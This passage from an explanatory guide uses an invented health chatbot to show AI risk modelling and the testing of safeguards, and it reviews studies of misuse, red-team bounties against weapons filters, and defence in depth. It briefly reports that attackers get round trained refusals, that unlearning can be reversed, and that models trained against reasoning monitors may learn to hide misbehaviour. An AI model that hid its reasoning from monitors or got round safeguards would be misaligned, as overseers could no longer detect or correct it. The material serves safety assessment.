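A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate requires every failure below it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. A small tree for the chatbot might look like this:

```
A user in an emergency gets no useful advice
└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ the reply plays down the symptoms
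   │  └─ the filter misses the message
   └─ AND
      ├─ the reply says to phone the nurse line
      └─ the line has closed for the night
```

With the invented figures from earlier sections, the upper branch accounts for 50 people a year and the lower one for 300. A team that had spent months improving the filter would see from the tree that the nurse line matters more.

Multiplying the overall failure rates at an AND gate gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. The model mishandles 1% of emergencies, and the filter misses 10% of all emergencies. If these failures were independent, both would occur in 0.1% of emergencies, affecting 20 people a year, which would just meet the team's limit. But a message such as "an elephant is sitting on my chest" is likely to defeat both the model and the filter, so the filter misses a quarter of the emergencies that the model mishandles,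 and the real figure is 50 people a year.

A *Bayesian network* can represent this connection. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which each item's probability depends on the items pointing to it.

```
                  ┌─> reply plays down the symptoms ─┐
unusual wording ──┤                                  ├─> unsafe reply reaches the user
                  └─> filter misses the message ─────┘
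```

The table gives one set of invented numbers that fits the diagram.

| | Unusual wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a year | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Emergencies the model mishandles | 80 (4%) | 120 (0.67%) |
| Share of messages the filter misses | 55% | 5% |
| Unsafe replies that reach users | 44 | 6 |

The total is 50, as expected. The team can also use the network to work backward from an outcome to its likely cause. If a nurse finds an unsafe reply that got past the filter, there is an 88% chance (44 out of 50) that the user worded the message unusually, so the engineers know where to look. When new evidence arrives, the team can change one probability and recalculate the rest.

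*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out some limits of Bayesian networks. A standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show a cycle in which false alarms teach users to ignore warnings, the operator changes the filter in response, and that change affects the number of false alarms. The number of probabilities needed also grows very quickly with the number of causes. An item with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them, one for each combination, and experts rarely have evidence for more than a few.

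### The chatbot as an event tree

An *event tree* runs forwards from a starting event and branches at each point where things could go well or badly. Suppose the team is unsure how well the filter works on real messages, and its best guess is that the chatbot misses 0.5% of emergencies.

```
20,000 emergencies a year
├─ 99.5%: the chatbot recognises the emergency
└─ 0.5%: it misses the emergency (100 people)
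   ├─ 70%: the user does not rely on the answer
   └─ 30%: the user relies on it (30 people)
      ├─ 90%: no serious harm
      └─ 10%: serious harm (3 people)
```

The estimate is therefore 20,000 × 0.5% × 30% × 10%, or 3 serious injuries a year. The percentages are uncertain, so the team also writes down the lowest and highest values it considers plausible for each. For the first step, these are 0.1% if the filter and the model fail independently and 1% if the filter does not help.

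| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies the chatbot misses | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Users who rely on the answer | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Those users who come to serious harm | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Serious injuries a year | 0.2 | 3 | 20 |

The highest result is a hundred times the lowest, even though no single step varies by more than a factor of ten. Both ends are unlikely, because all three steps would have to be at their highest values, or all at their lowest, at the same time. A *Monte Carlo simulation* can estimate how unlikely. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the team considers every doubling equally plausible, a miss rate between 0.1% and 0.2% is as likely as one between 0.4% and 0.8%. Under that assumption, and if the three steps are independent, nine results in ten fall between about 0.5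 and 8 injuries a year.

For a decision-maker, the range is more useful than the single figure of 3. An operator willing to accept 25 serious injuries a year could go ahead wherever the true value lies in the range, while one willing to accept only one in ten years could not. (A later section covers how to choose such a limit.) If the limit is 5, the true value could be above or below it, so the operator needs better evidence or another safeguard before deciding.

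The range also shows which evidence to get first. If a user trial found that exactly 30% of people rely on the answer, the estimate would still range from 0.3 to 12. But if the team tested 3,000 representative emergency conversations and found no misses, it could say with 95% confidence that the chatbot misses no more than about 0.1% of them, which would lower the highest estimate from 20 to 2.

However, the range covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the tree. The tree starts with emergencies the chatbot misses, so it leaves out the 300 people a year who get the approved reply and find the nurse line closed. If 30% of them wait until morning and 10% of those are seriously harmed, that adds 9 injuries, and the best guess rises from 3 to 12. To estimate the marginal risk, the team would also need a second tree for people who use a search engine instead.

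"Serious harm" also covers injuries of very different severity. An average of 3 injuries could mean three broken wrists or three heart attacks. If one in ten of the serious injuries is fatal, the best guess includes about one death every three years, and the operator should see that figure separately.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use fault trees and event trees in *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates the likelihood and severity of chains of events. They can often rely on records of how parts fail. Nobody has such records for a general-purpose AI model, or a way to divide one into parts with known failure rates. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues therefore altered the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, choosing breadth over depth on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often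 more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors begin with a list of the system's *aspects*, in four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Keep up a long, reassuring conversation |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows | Drug doses |
| Affordances | The inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | A web page that is open all night |
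| Impact domains | Where harm would occur | Patients' health, the ambulance service |

Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, keep everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm the system could cause by doing something either well or badly. A chatbot that is very good at calming people could persuade a man with chest pain to stay at home, while one that is bad at arithmetic could give him the wrong dose. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of aspects, since two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

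They then trace the path from aspect to harm in both directions. Going forwards, they might start from the web page that is open all night and follow a user who writes at two in the morning. Going backwards, they might start from a patient whose fever went untreated, ask what must have happened just before, and arrive at the closed nurse line. The backward trace is more likely to find this hazard because it starts from the patient, so nobody has to suspect the software first.

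Assessors estimate the likelihood of each step and combine the results. For deliberate misuse, they might multiply the chance that the ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Other tests can supply evidence for a step. For example, if a red team gets round a filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that figure as a starting estimate for one of the probabilities and adjust it for how closely the test resembled real use.

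The final estimates are bands, not exact figures. There are six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine levels of likelihood, from fairly common to less than one in a trillion. A standard table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is also a risk matrix, but every band has a numerical definition, so two assessors at least mean the same thing by "level 6".

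Likelihood bands this wide suit catastrophes better than everyday harm. The top band covers every probability above about 10%. If the chatbot causes an average of 0.2 serious injuries a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 18%, and if it causes an average of 20, at least one is practically certain. Both probabilities fall in the top band, so only the severity level could distinguish the two cases.

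When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the team records the highest remaining estimate. The report card likewise shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects. Using the highest value makes it harder to hide a serious risk in an average, but a team that examines more scenarios will tend to report a higher level. Comparing two systems is therefore fair only if the assessors searched for risks equally thoroughly.

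Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend heavily on judgement and may not be perfectly reproducible, and that a deep assessment takes considerable time and expertise. Their spreadsheet version of the method was still an early test version when they described it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method's choice of scenarios as systematic but potentially overwhelming. They instead model fewer scenarios in more detail.

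### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

That group works mainly at SaferAI, a research organisation, and in December 2025 it published one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on the misuse of AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to espionage by states. All nine have the same structure:

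expected damage a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success. They would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the total would slightly more than double. A test that looked at only one factor would miss most of this increase. SaferAI's results also showed no single factor as the main source of added risk across the scenarios.

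For each scenario, the researchers first used past incidents and reports to estimate the damage without AI, and had a specialist review the figures. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. They defined ability by scores on two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The researchers assumed that attackers can get round any safeguards and that defenders do not improve in response, so the estimates may be too high if either assumption is wrong.

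### What the experts and the language models estimated

No data connect a benchmark score to the number of criminals, so the researchers used *expert elicitation*, a structured way to obtain estimates and uncertainty ranges from specialists. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor and level of ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a discussion led by experienced forecasters, they revised their estimates privately.

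This can require each expert to give 50 sets of estimates for one scenario in each of two rounds, which may explain why most of those approached did not take part. Nine people can still provide a useful range of informed opinion, but those with the most time for such a study may not know the most about ransomware.

The experts differed greatly in how well they seemed to judge their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, so the researchers measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges matched the distance between their best guesses and the group's average. Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Because the scores measure consistency with the group rather than accuracy, a lone expert with a narrow range may still be right. Other irregularities are harder to defend.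 One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. They compared its answers with those of the human experts on the one scenario both had assessed.

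| | Language model compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, such as the chance that a step succeeds | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Spread between the estimators | Smaller |
| Increase in total risk | Much smaller, in some cases by a factor of more than ten |

The last difference can be so large because the estimates are multiplied together. If one group's estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack are each 70% lower than the other group's, and the two groups agree on everything else, its total is 91% lower.

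No one knows which group is closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate panels of simulated experts, cites evidence that language models come close to the accuracy of human crowds in forecasting events whose outcomes are known. That is encouraging, but estimates of how many criminals a new AI model will attract can't be checked against a known outcome. The small spread between the simulated experts' estimates is also weak evidence of agreement, because all five experts were the same model.

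### Added risk in seven of nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues estimated that AI at the level available in 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for fraudulent emails from amateurs. The estimated risk fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states.

The researchers give two reasons for the fall. The first is the language model's rationale that the AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is plausible. The second is that the model tended to produce narrow, symmetrical ranges where the figures without AI had a long upper tail, and this alone can lower an average. Suppose nine attacks in ten cause $1 million of damage and the tenth causes $50 million. The average is $5.9 million. An estimate that leaves out the rare case and gives a narrow range around $1 million will make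 AI appear to have cut the damage by more than four-fifths. Some of the reported fall is therefore probably an artefact of the narrow ranges, and the same problem could have hidden part of the increase elsewhere.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and offer them as illustrations of what such models could provide. They think the results may still help with comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. Those comparisons also require some caution, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on a language model that gave lower estimates than people did in the only scenario with estimates from both.

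The benchmark levels are also out of date. The 2025 results assume an AI system that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge in its test. *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%. *CT0* (October 2026) reports that the best systems rose from under 20% to above 80% in two years, and that solving whole challenges no longer separates the strongest models. On BountyBench, *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that detected 44 of 46 flaws (96%). This isn't directly comparable with the 12.5%, because the researchers counted a flaw as detected if the system reported an equivalent finding.

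SaferAI also estimated the risk from an AI system that could solve everything in both benchmarks, and the totals were significantly higher than at the 2025 level. Those estimates now reflect current systems better than the seven-of-nine result does, at least for the factors that depend on Cybench. But because AI systems can now solve almost all of Cybench, estimating risk from benchmark scores requires harder tests. *CT0* splits the Cybench challenges into smaller tasks and allows one attempt at each, which lowers the best score to 56.1%. SaferAI could not simply use that score in its models, because it measures something different from the original Cybench score.

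### The dispute over false precision

It is reasonable to question publishing such numbers when even the people who produced them advise against relying on them. Figures can make guesses look like measurements. A manager who hears "three serious injuries a year" may remember the 3 and forget that the range ran from 0.2 to 20. More detail can make this worse. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that the available data justified more complex models, and thought such models could give a false sense of accuracy while depending heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

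Estimating harm is also difficult because the uncertain quantities in a model may be related. A model with five such quantities has ten pairs to consider, and one with ten quantities has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the quantities as independent, although this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one part of a cyberattack is likely to be good at others. In the example of the chatbot's filter, assuming independence lowered the estimate from 50 people a year to 20.

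Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts identify exactly where they disagree. Suppose two doctors both call the harm from the chatbot's missed emergencies "moderate". One thinks 20% of users rely on the answer and 20% of those come to serious harm. The other thinks the figures are 50% and 8%. Both would therefore expect serious harm in 4 of every 100 missed emergencies. But the first doctor would concentrate on the most dangerous illnesses, and the second would try to make users rely on the chatbot less. Without numbers for each step, they might not notice that they disagree.

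People can also check numerical predictions against what happens. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly figures show no rise, someone can ask why, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands because they regard exact probabilities for unprecedented events as spurious, but they still prefer bands to merely stating that something is plausible.

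The case for using numbers is stronger, provided people use them mainly for discussion among those who can see the assumptions. Leaving out the figures would not improve the doctors' guesses and would make them harder to correct. This argument gives much less support to using a single figure to decide whether a company may release a product.

### Checking models of events that have not happened

Jackson and colleagues' workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants said that validation is one of the least developed parts of the field, since there are no past AI catastrophes to compare the models with. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, and Wisakanto is also an author, so the doubts it reports come from people who want risk models to succeed.

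Researchers can still check parts of a model. In a *sensitivity analysis*, they change one input at a time to see how much the result changes. They can also check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. These checks show where better evidence would help, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. For example, the chatbot's event tree would give stable results every year even though it omits the nurse line.

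Checking one step of a model against an experiment provides stronger evidence. If modellers assume that AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing some task, an uplift study can test that assumption, even though nobody can test the whole chain. Workshop participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions and the evidence for each, and to update a model when something important changes rather than on a fixed date. The rise in Cybench scores would be a good reason to update SaferAI's models.

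Participants suggested that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on total risk, because nobody can model every scenario. A team can use a lower bound to help choose between safeguards, but not to show that the risk is below a limit. If the chatbot's tree estimates 3 injuries and the limit is 5, the operator has not shown that the product is acceptable, because the missing branches could add more than 2.

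Participants also expected the field to need several models, as in weather forecasting. Two models might give very different totals but agree that one safeguard helps more than another, and that agreement may be enough to act on. The agreement is more convincing if the models use different sources. Two models that take their estimates from the same language model could agree because both contain its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues raise the related concern that using simulated experts is circular, because they rely on the same kind of technology whose risks they are estimating.

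### How far to trust the estimates

Risk matrices are easy to repeat and appear in international standards, but their faults are mathematical, so more practice will not remove them. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks have clear rules and decades of use in other fields. Two analysts who start with the same tree and probabilities will get the same answer, but they are much less certain to draw the same tree for an AI system. Neither Wisakanto and colleagues nor SaferAI reports a test in which separate teams assessed the same system.

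Expert elicitation also has established procedures, but SaferAI's study shows that experts in a small group can differ widely even when they all follow them. No accepted standard exists for combining these methods into a model of AI risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

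Operators can check estimates of everyday harms against outcomes, though this can take longer than people expect. If the chatbot causes an average of 3 serious injuries a year, about one year in twenty will pass without any, so one such year would prove little. The operator would learn faster by checking earlier steps of the tree, such as missed emergencies, which should number about 100 a year.

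## Reducing risks and testing the safeguards

The team behind the invented health chatbot now estimates 3 serious injuries a year from missed emergencies and 9 more from the closed nurse line. To reduce them, it can use an order of preference from safety engineering, set out in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Engineers first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. Where they can't, they add guards or other protection, and they rely on warnings and instructions only for the remaining risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a property of the design is likely to keep working, whereas a guard can fail or people can bypass it, and users may not follow a warning.

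| | Emergencies the chatbot misses | The closed nurse line |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Stop answering questions about symptoms, and only help people prepare for appointments | Give out a number that somebody answers day and night |
| Add protection | A filter, or a second program that checks each conversation | A program that looks up the opening hours before the chatbot gives the number |
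| Warn and instruct | A notice that the chatbot can be wrong | The opening hours beside the number |

For the nurse line, the first option is clearly best if such a number exists. The look-up program works only while the hospital keeps its published hours current, and the printed hours leave a patient with a fever at one in the morning to work out what to do instead. Missed emergencies are harder to address because the design change removes most of what people use the chatbot for, so the operator will be tempted to go straight to filters and notices.

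A warning helps only the people who see it. Gregory reported in the Guardian (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*) that Google played down warnings that its AI-generated medical advice might be wrong. Google had said its summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice.

### Four places where safeguards act

AI researchers more often sort safeguards by where they act. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish safeguards that act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system and the wider society. They put data safeguards first because these come closest to safe design.

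Developers can filter the *training data* so that a model never learns dangerous information, for example by removing virology papers that could help someone make a weapon. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can be ten times as effective as later defences at stopping people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on simple tendencies such as offensive language. Filtering would not help the chatbot, because a model that had never read about heart attacks could not recognise one.

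Developers commonly safeguard the model itself through adversarial training, in which they write attacks and train the model to resist them. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), reports that the success rates of one common kind of attack had been falling, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Developers can train only against attacks they have examples of, so people keep finding new ones. Another method, "unlearning", suppresses knowledge the model already has, but researchers have reversed it by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples.

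These results make it harder to apply the order of preference to AI. Training a model looks like design, but it is closer to a guard if people can undo or get round its effects. Design decisions about what the product does and who can use it are probably the most likely to last.

Safeguards in the *surrounding system* include filters on requests and replies, limits on what an AI agent can access, and people who approve its decisions. The best evidence is for filters, and it includes the trial described below. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because people tend to trust AI systems more than they should.

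In the *wider society*, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences. This could stop an attacker no matter which AI model helped plan the attack. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most measures of this kind work against risks from AI, and they call current efforts "largely untested".

### Five questions for a safeguard test

Testing a safeguard starts with measuring what it stops. The chatbot's emergency filter flags 18,000 of the 20,000 emergencies, or 90%, but only three-quarters of those the model mishandles. The number of people the filter protects depends on the lower rate.

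Testers also need to know what the safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. The filter adds its warning to 82,000 conversations that involve no emergency, about 8% of all such conversations. Only 18% of its warnings are correct in real use, where emergencies are rare, whereas 92% would be correct in a test set made up half of emergencies and half of harmless messages. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of filters that look for malicious instructions, compares filters at a fixed, low false-alarm rate because harmless messages often dominate real traffic, so even a modest rate of false alarms can make a safeguard unusable.

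The third question is what resources the filter takes, including computing and other people's time. If one false alarm in a hundred leads to an ambulance call, the filter causes 820 needless calls a year. People do act on overly cautious advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed tools that advise patients how urgently to seek care. It found that their advice was too urgent in 8% to 29% of cases and not urgent enough in 2% to 17%. In one of the reviewed studies, 60% of users who got overly urgent advice intended to follow it.

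Tests should also cover people who adapt to the safeguard. Standard tests often use examples similar to those the safeguard learned from, which makes it look more robust than it is. Attackers are the obvious concern, but ordinary users adapt too. Someone with a cold who gets a warning after writing "can't breathe" may write "all blocked up" next time, and may use the same phrase later when they have serious trouble breathing.

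Finally, the safeguard has to keep working after an update. A program that checks replies may fail when a new model words them differently. The operator can rerun its held-back test messages, including the harmless ones, before each release.

### An outside test of a crisis banner

Outsiders tested a real safeguard of this kind soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The product can show a banner with a link to a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts and sent the product 16 versions of each. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions, and never in the 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought of a method than for people who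 had.

The banner appeared all 16 times for one patient, but it never appeared when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message, even though the results had no bearing on the danger. Changing one irrelevant detail, as in the chatbot team's test with apologies, is an easy way to test any safeguard.

The study attracted more attention for its finding that ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. That figure comes from four descriptions of two illnesses and may depend on the test's multiple-choice format. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the same cases to six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On the four emergency descriptions, the failure rate was 17% in the original format, 50% when the models answered in their own words, and 21% when they answered a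 patient-style message with a single letter. All the failures in the models' own words were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which counted as less than an emergency in the scoring.

A before-and-after comparison should therefore also keep the answer format fixed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results are not evidence about the banner. OpenAI may have changed the product since the first study, which covered a single point in time.

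### A trial of filters against weapons misuse

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's older system used one filter for requests and another for replies. A newer design reads each reply together with the request that led to it, but this took about 50% more computing power. The researchers then added a first filter that uses less computing power. It reads everything and passes about a tenth of it to the stronger filter.

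Red teams could earn bounties for finding a single attack method that worked across eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Because the red teams put more effort into some designs than others, the researchers compared the designs by vulnerabilities found per query.

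| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The newer designs look twice as good, but the counts are small. If the second design were no better than the first, red teams would still do this badly against it about one time in four by chance. This calculation understates the uncertainty because testers learn from earlier attempts, so their queries are not independent. The first two designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and bounties for the third.

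Anthropic's final version adds a check of the model's internal activity that takes very little computing. Over more than 1,700 hours of testing, this version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of all the designs, and nobody found an attack that drew out all eight answers in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The researchers also ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The final version needed less than a fortieth of the computing of the second design.

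This is unusually good evidence because it covers false alarms and cost as well as attacks. It is weaker on the most determined attackers. Experts working outside the bounty programme found attacks on the third design that worked across the questions, although they needed much effort and automated tools. All the researchers work at Anthropic. The filters deal with only one group of dangers and would not help a man with chest pain, for example.

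### Layers that fail together

Because every safeguard has gaps, developers combine several, a strategy called *defence in depth*. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. How much a second safeguard helps depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first.

Suppose the chatbot's operator adds a checker, a second AI model that reads each conversation and alerts the user if the chatbot has missed an emergency. In tests, the checker catches 90% of emergencies. If it also catches 90% of the 100 that the chatbot misses each year, 10 remain, and the expected number of serious injuries falls from 3 to 0.3. But the chatbot tends to miss unusual messages, such as the one about an elephant on the chest, and the checker may miss them too. If it catches only 40% of the emergencies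 the chatbot misses, 60 remain, and the expected number of serious injuries falls only to 1.8.

The general rule is:

chance that both fail = chance that the chatbot fails × chance that the checker fails *when the chatbot has failed*

As in the fault tree, the team can multiply the two ordinary failure rates, 0.5% and 10%, only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the checker does no worse on cases the chatbot missed than on any others. If the layers share blind spots, the second factor is 60% instead of 10%.

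An ordinary test of the checker would not show whether it catches 90% or 40% of the emergencies that the chatbot misses. The chatbot misses only one emergency in 200, or 100 in 20,000. The checker could catch 40 of those 100 and 17,960 of the other 19,900 and still score 90% overall. The team has to test it on emergencies that the chatbot has already missed. Twenty would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart, but the team would need about 4,000 emergency conversations to collect them.

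*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but once in ten times if they always failed in the same conditions. The paper examines seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concludes that many of the techniques share weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical, so it does not measure the size of the overlap.

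*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. A more accurate checker could therefore score better on tests and still share more of the chatbot's errors, and buying it from another company may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they were wrong in the same places, so using one to back up the other gained little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that many formulas for combining models' judgements assume that the models err independently, and fail when they don't.

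Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail at the same time. An emergency number fixed at the top of the page works even if no program recognises the heart attack, although the user still has to recognise it. Some causes can still make almost all the safeguards fail at once. If a user never mentions the chest pain, the chatbot, the checker and a nurse reading the transcript will probably all miss the heart attack.

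### Fixing reports one by one

Developers add many safeguards in response to complaints. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that the Guardian criticised Google's AI summaries about liver tests, which gave normal ranges without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Google then removed the summaries for two of the questions, but slightly reworded versions of the questions still produced summaries. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that these were also gone a few hours after the story appeared. Google said its clinicians had found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate, and that it makes broad improvements where summaries lack context.

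Fixing reported failures is fast, and nobody has to argue about whether the failures are real. But a fix may cover only the wording in the report, and research cited by Ziosi and colleagues found that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any visible response or correction.

A hazard record lets a team compare fixes before choosing one. With both hazards included, the chatbot's expected total is 12 serious injuries a year. The checker, even at its best, would reduce that to 9.3, while a phone number that somebody always answers would reduce it to 3. A team that worked only from complaints would probably choose the checker, because the transcript looks safe even when the nurse line fails.

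The record contains only hazards that somebody has thought of, and a team can spend months on entries that never cause harm while users run into something new. It makes sense to use both methods, by entering each user report in the record and looking for its cause. For example, if the team traces a wrong answer about liver tests to the system giving a normal range without asking about the patient, the repair can also cover kidney and thyroid tests, which nobody has complained about yet.

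### When a fix moves the harm

A safeguard can reduce one harm by passing the burden to someone else. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes this in academic publishing, where journals try to detect improper use of AI. Sophisticated participants may adapt to the controls, while ordinary ones continue to bear the false accusations and extra work. The chatbot's safeguard similarly protects its users, but its false alarms burden ambulance crews and the patients waiting for them.

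Even when a team removes a hazard by design, harm can occur elsewhere as a result. In the invented user trial, out of 20,000 people with emergencies, 694 stayed at home after using the chatbot and 1,000 after using a search engine. If the operator stopped the chatbot from answering questions about symptoms and everyone went back to searching, the chatbot would no longer mislead anyone, but 306 more people a year would stay at home. The team can therefore follow the order of preference safely only if it counts harm wherever it occurs.

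A fix may also create a new hazard. Some developers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs of bad behaviour. In the update, Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers then train the model on what they find, it may learn to hide the suspicious reasoning and still misbehave. Monitoring the reasoning would then no longer reveal the problem. A team can guard against this by treating each new safeguard as a change to the system and adding the safeguard's possible failures to the hazard record.

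### How mature safeguard testing is

The order of preference is part of an accepted standard, but there is no agreement on how training and filters fit into it. Filter tests have the clearest procedures, and other people can repeat them if they have access to the system and use the same rules. It is less certain that assessors will agree. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, two AI judges disagreed about 11.5% of the models' free-text answers to patient-style messages, and a doctor who reviewed some of the hardest cases often disagreed with the standard.

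How well safeguards work outside tests is much less clear. The November 2025 update describes their effectiveness as often uncertain and variable across time and uses, partly because models change too quickly for realistic testing. It also finds few shared measures of how mature a safeguard is. The 2026 report adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for listing possible tests of its safeguards without committing to them, and for letting an internal advisory group decide whether protection was sufficient. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child abuse material, reports that ways to assess whole AI systems are lacking and that studies of how people use platforms remain uncommon.

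Live conversations could supply some of the missing evidence about the chatbot's checker. Nurses could review a representative sample of 3,000 emergency conversations that took place after the operator added the checker. They should find one or two that both programs missed if the programs fail independently, and about nine if the checker tends to miss the same emergencies as the chatbot.

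## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the operator of the invented health chatbot has replaced the nurse line with a number that somebody always answers, and has added the checker, which shares many of the chatbot's blind spots. That leaves 60 missed emergencies a year and a best guess of 1.8 serious injuries. More testing could narrow the estimate, but somebody would still have to decide how much harm to accept in return for the chatbot's benefits to everyone else.

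### Why the limit should come first

Whether 1.8 serious injuries a year is acceptable depends on the rule. The chatbot fails if the team promised in advance to allow no more than 1 a year, but it passes if the team compares it with a telephone advice line that leads to 2.5 when it handles the same 20,000 emergencies. When there are several respectable rules, at least one will nearly always permit the launch. A team that sees the 1.8 before it picks a rule will probably find good reasons to prefer the telephone comparison, even if everyone is honest, because by then the company has paid for the product and told customers when it will open.

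Changing the units of a limit can also relax it without anyone noticing. The team originally allowed 20 mishandled emergencies a year. By the event tree's percentages, 20 missed emergencies lead to 0.6 serious injuries, so a limit of 1 serious injury would allow about 33 missed emergencies.

The team also has to decide how sure it must be. Under the assumptions of the earlier simulation, there is about a 58% chance that the true figure is above 1 serious injury a year, and a 20% chance that it is above 2.5. The chatbot does better than the telephone line on the best guess alone, but it fails that comparison too if the team wants 95% confidence, because the top of the range is nearly 5.

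People have to choose the limit, because no formula produces it. The operator earns income from a risk that patients bear, so it is badly placed to choose the limit alone. There may be good reason to change the limit as people learn more. If the team changes it, they can record their reasons and judge the current product by both the old limit and the new one.

### Limits from older industries

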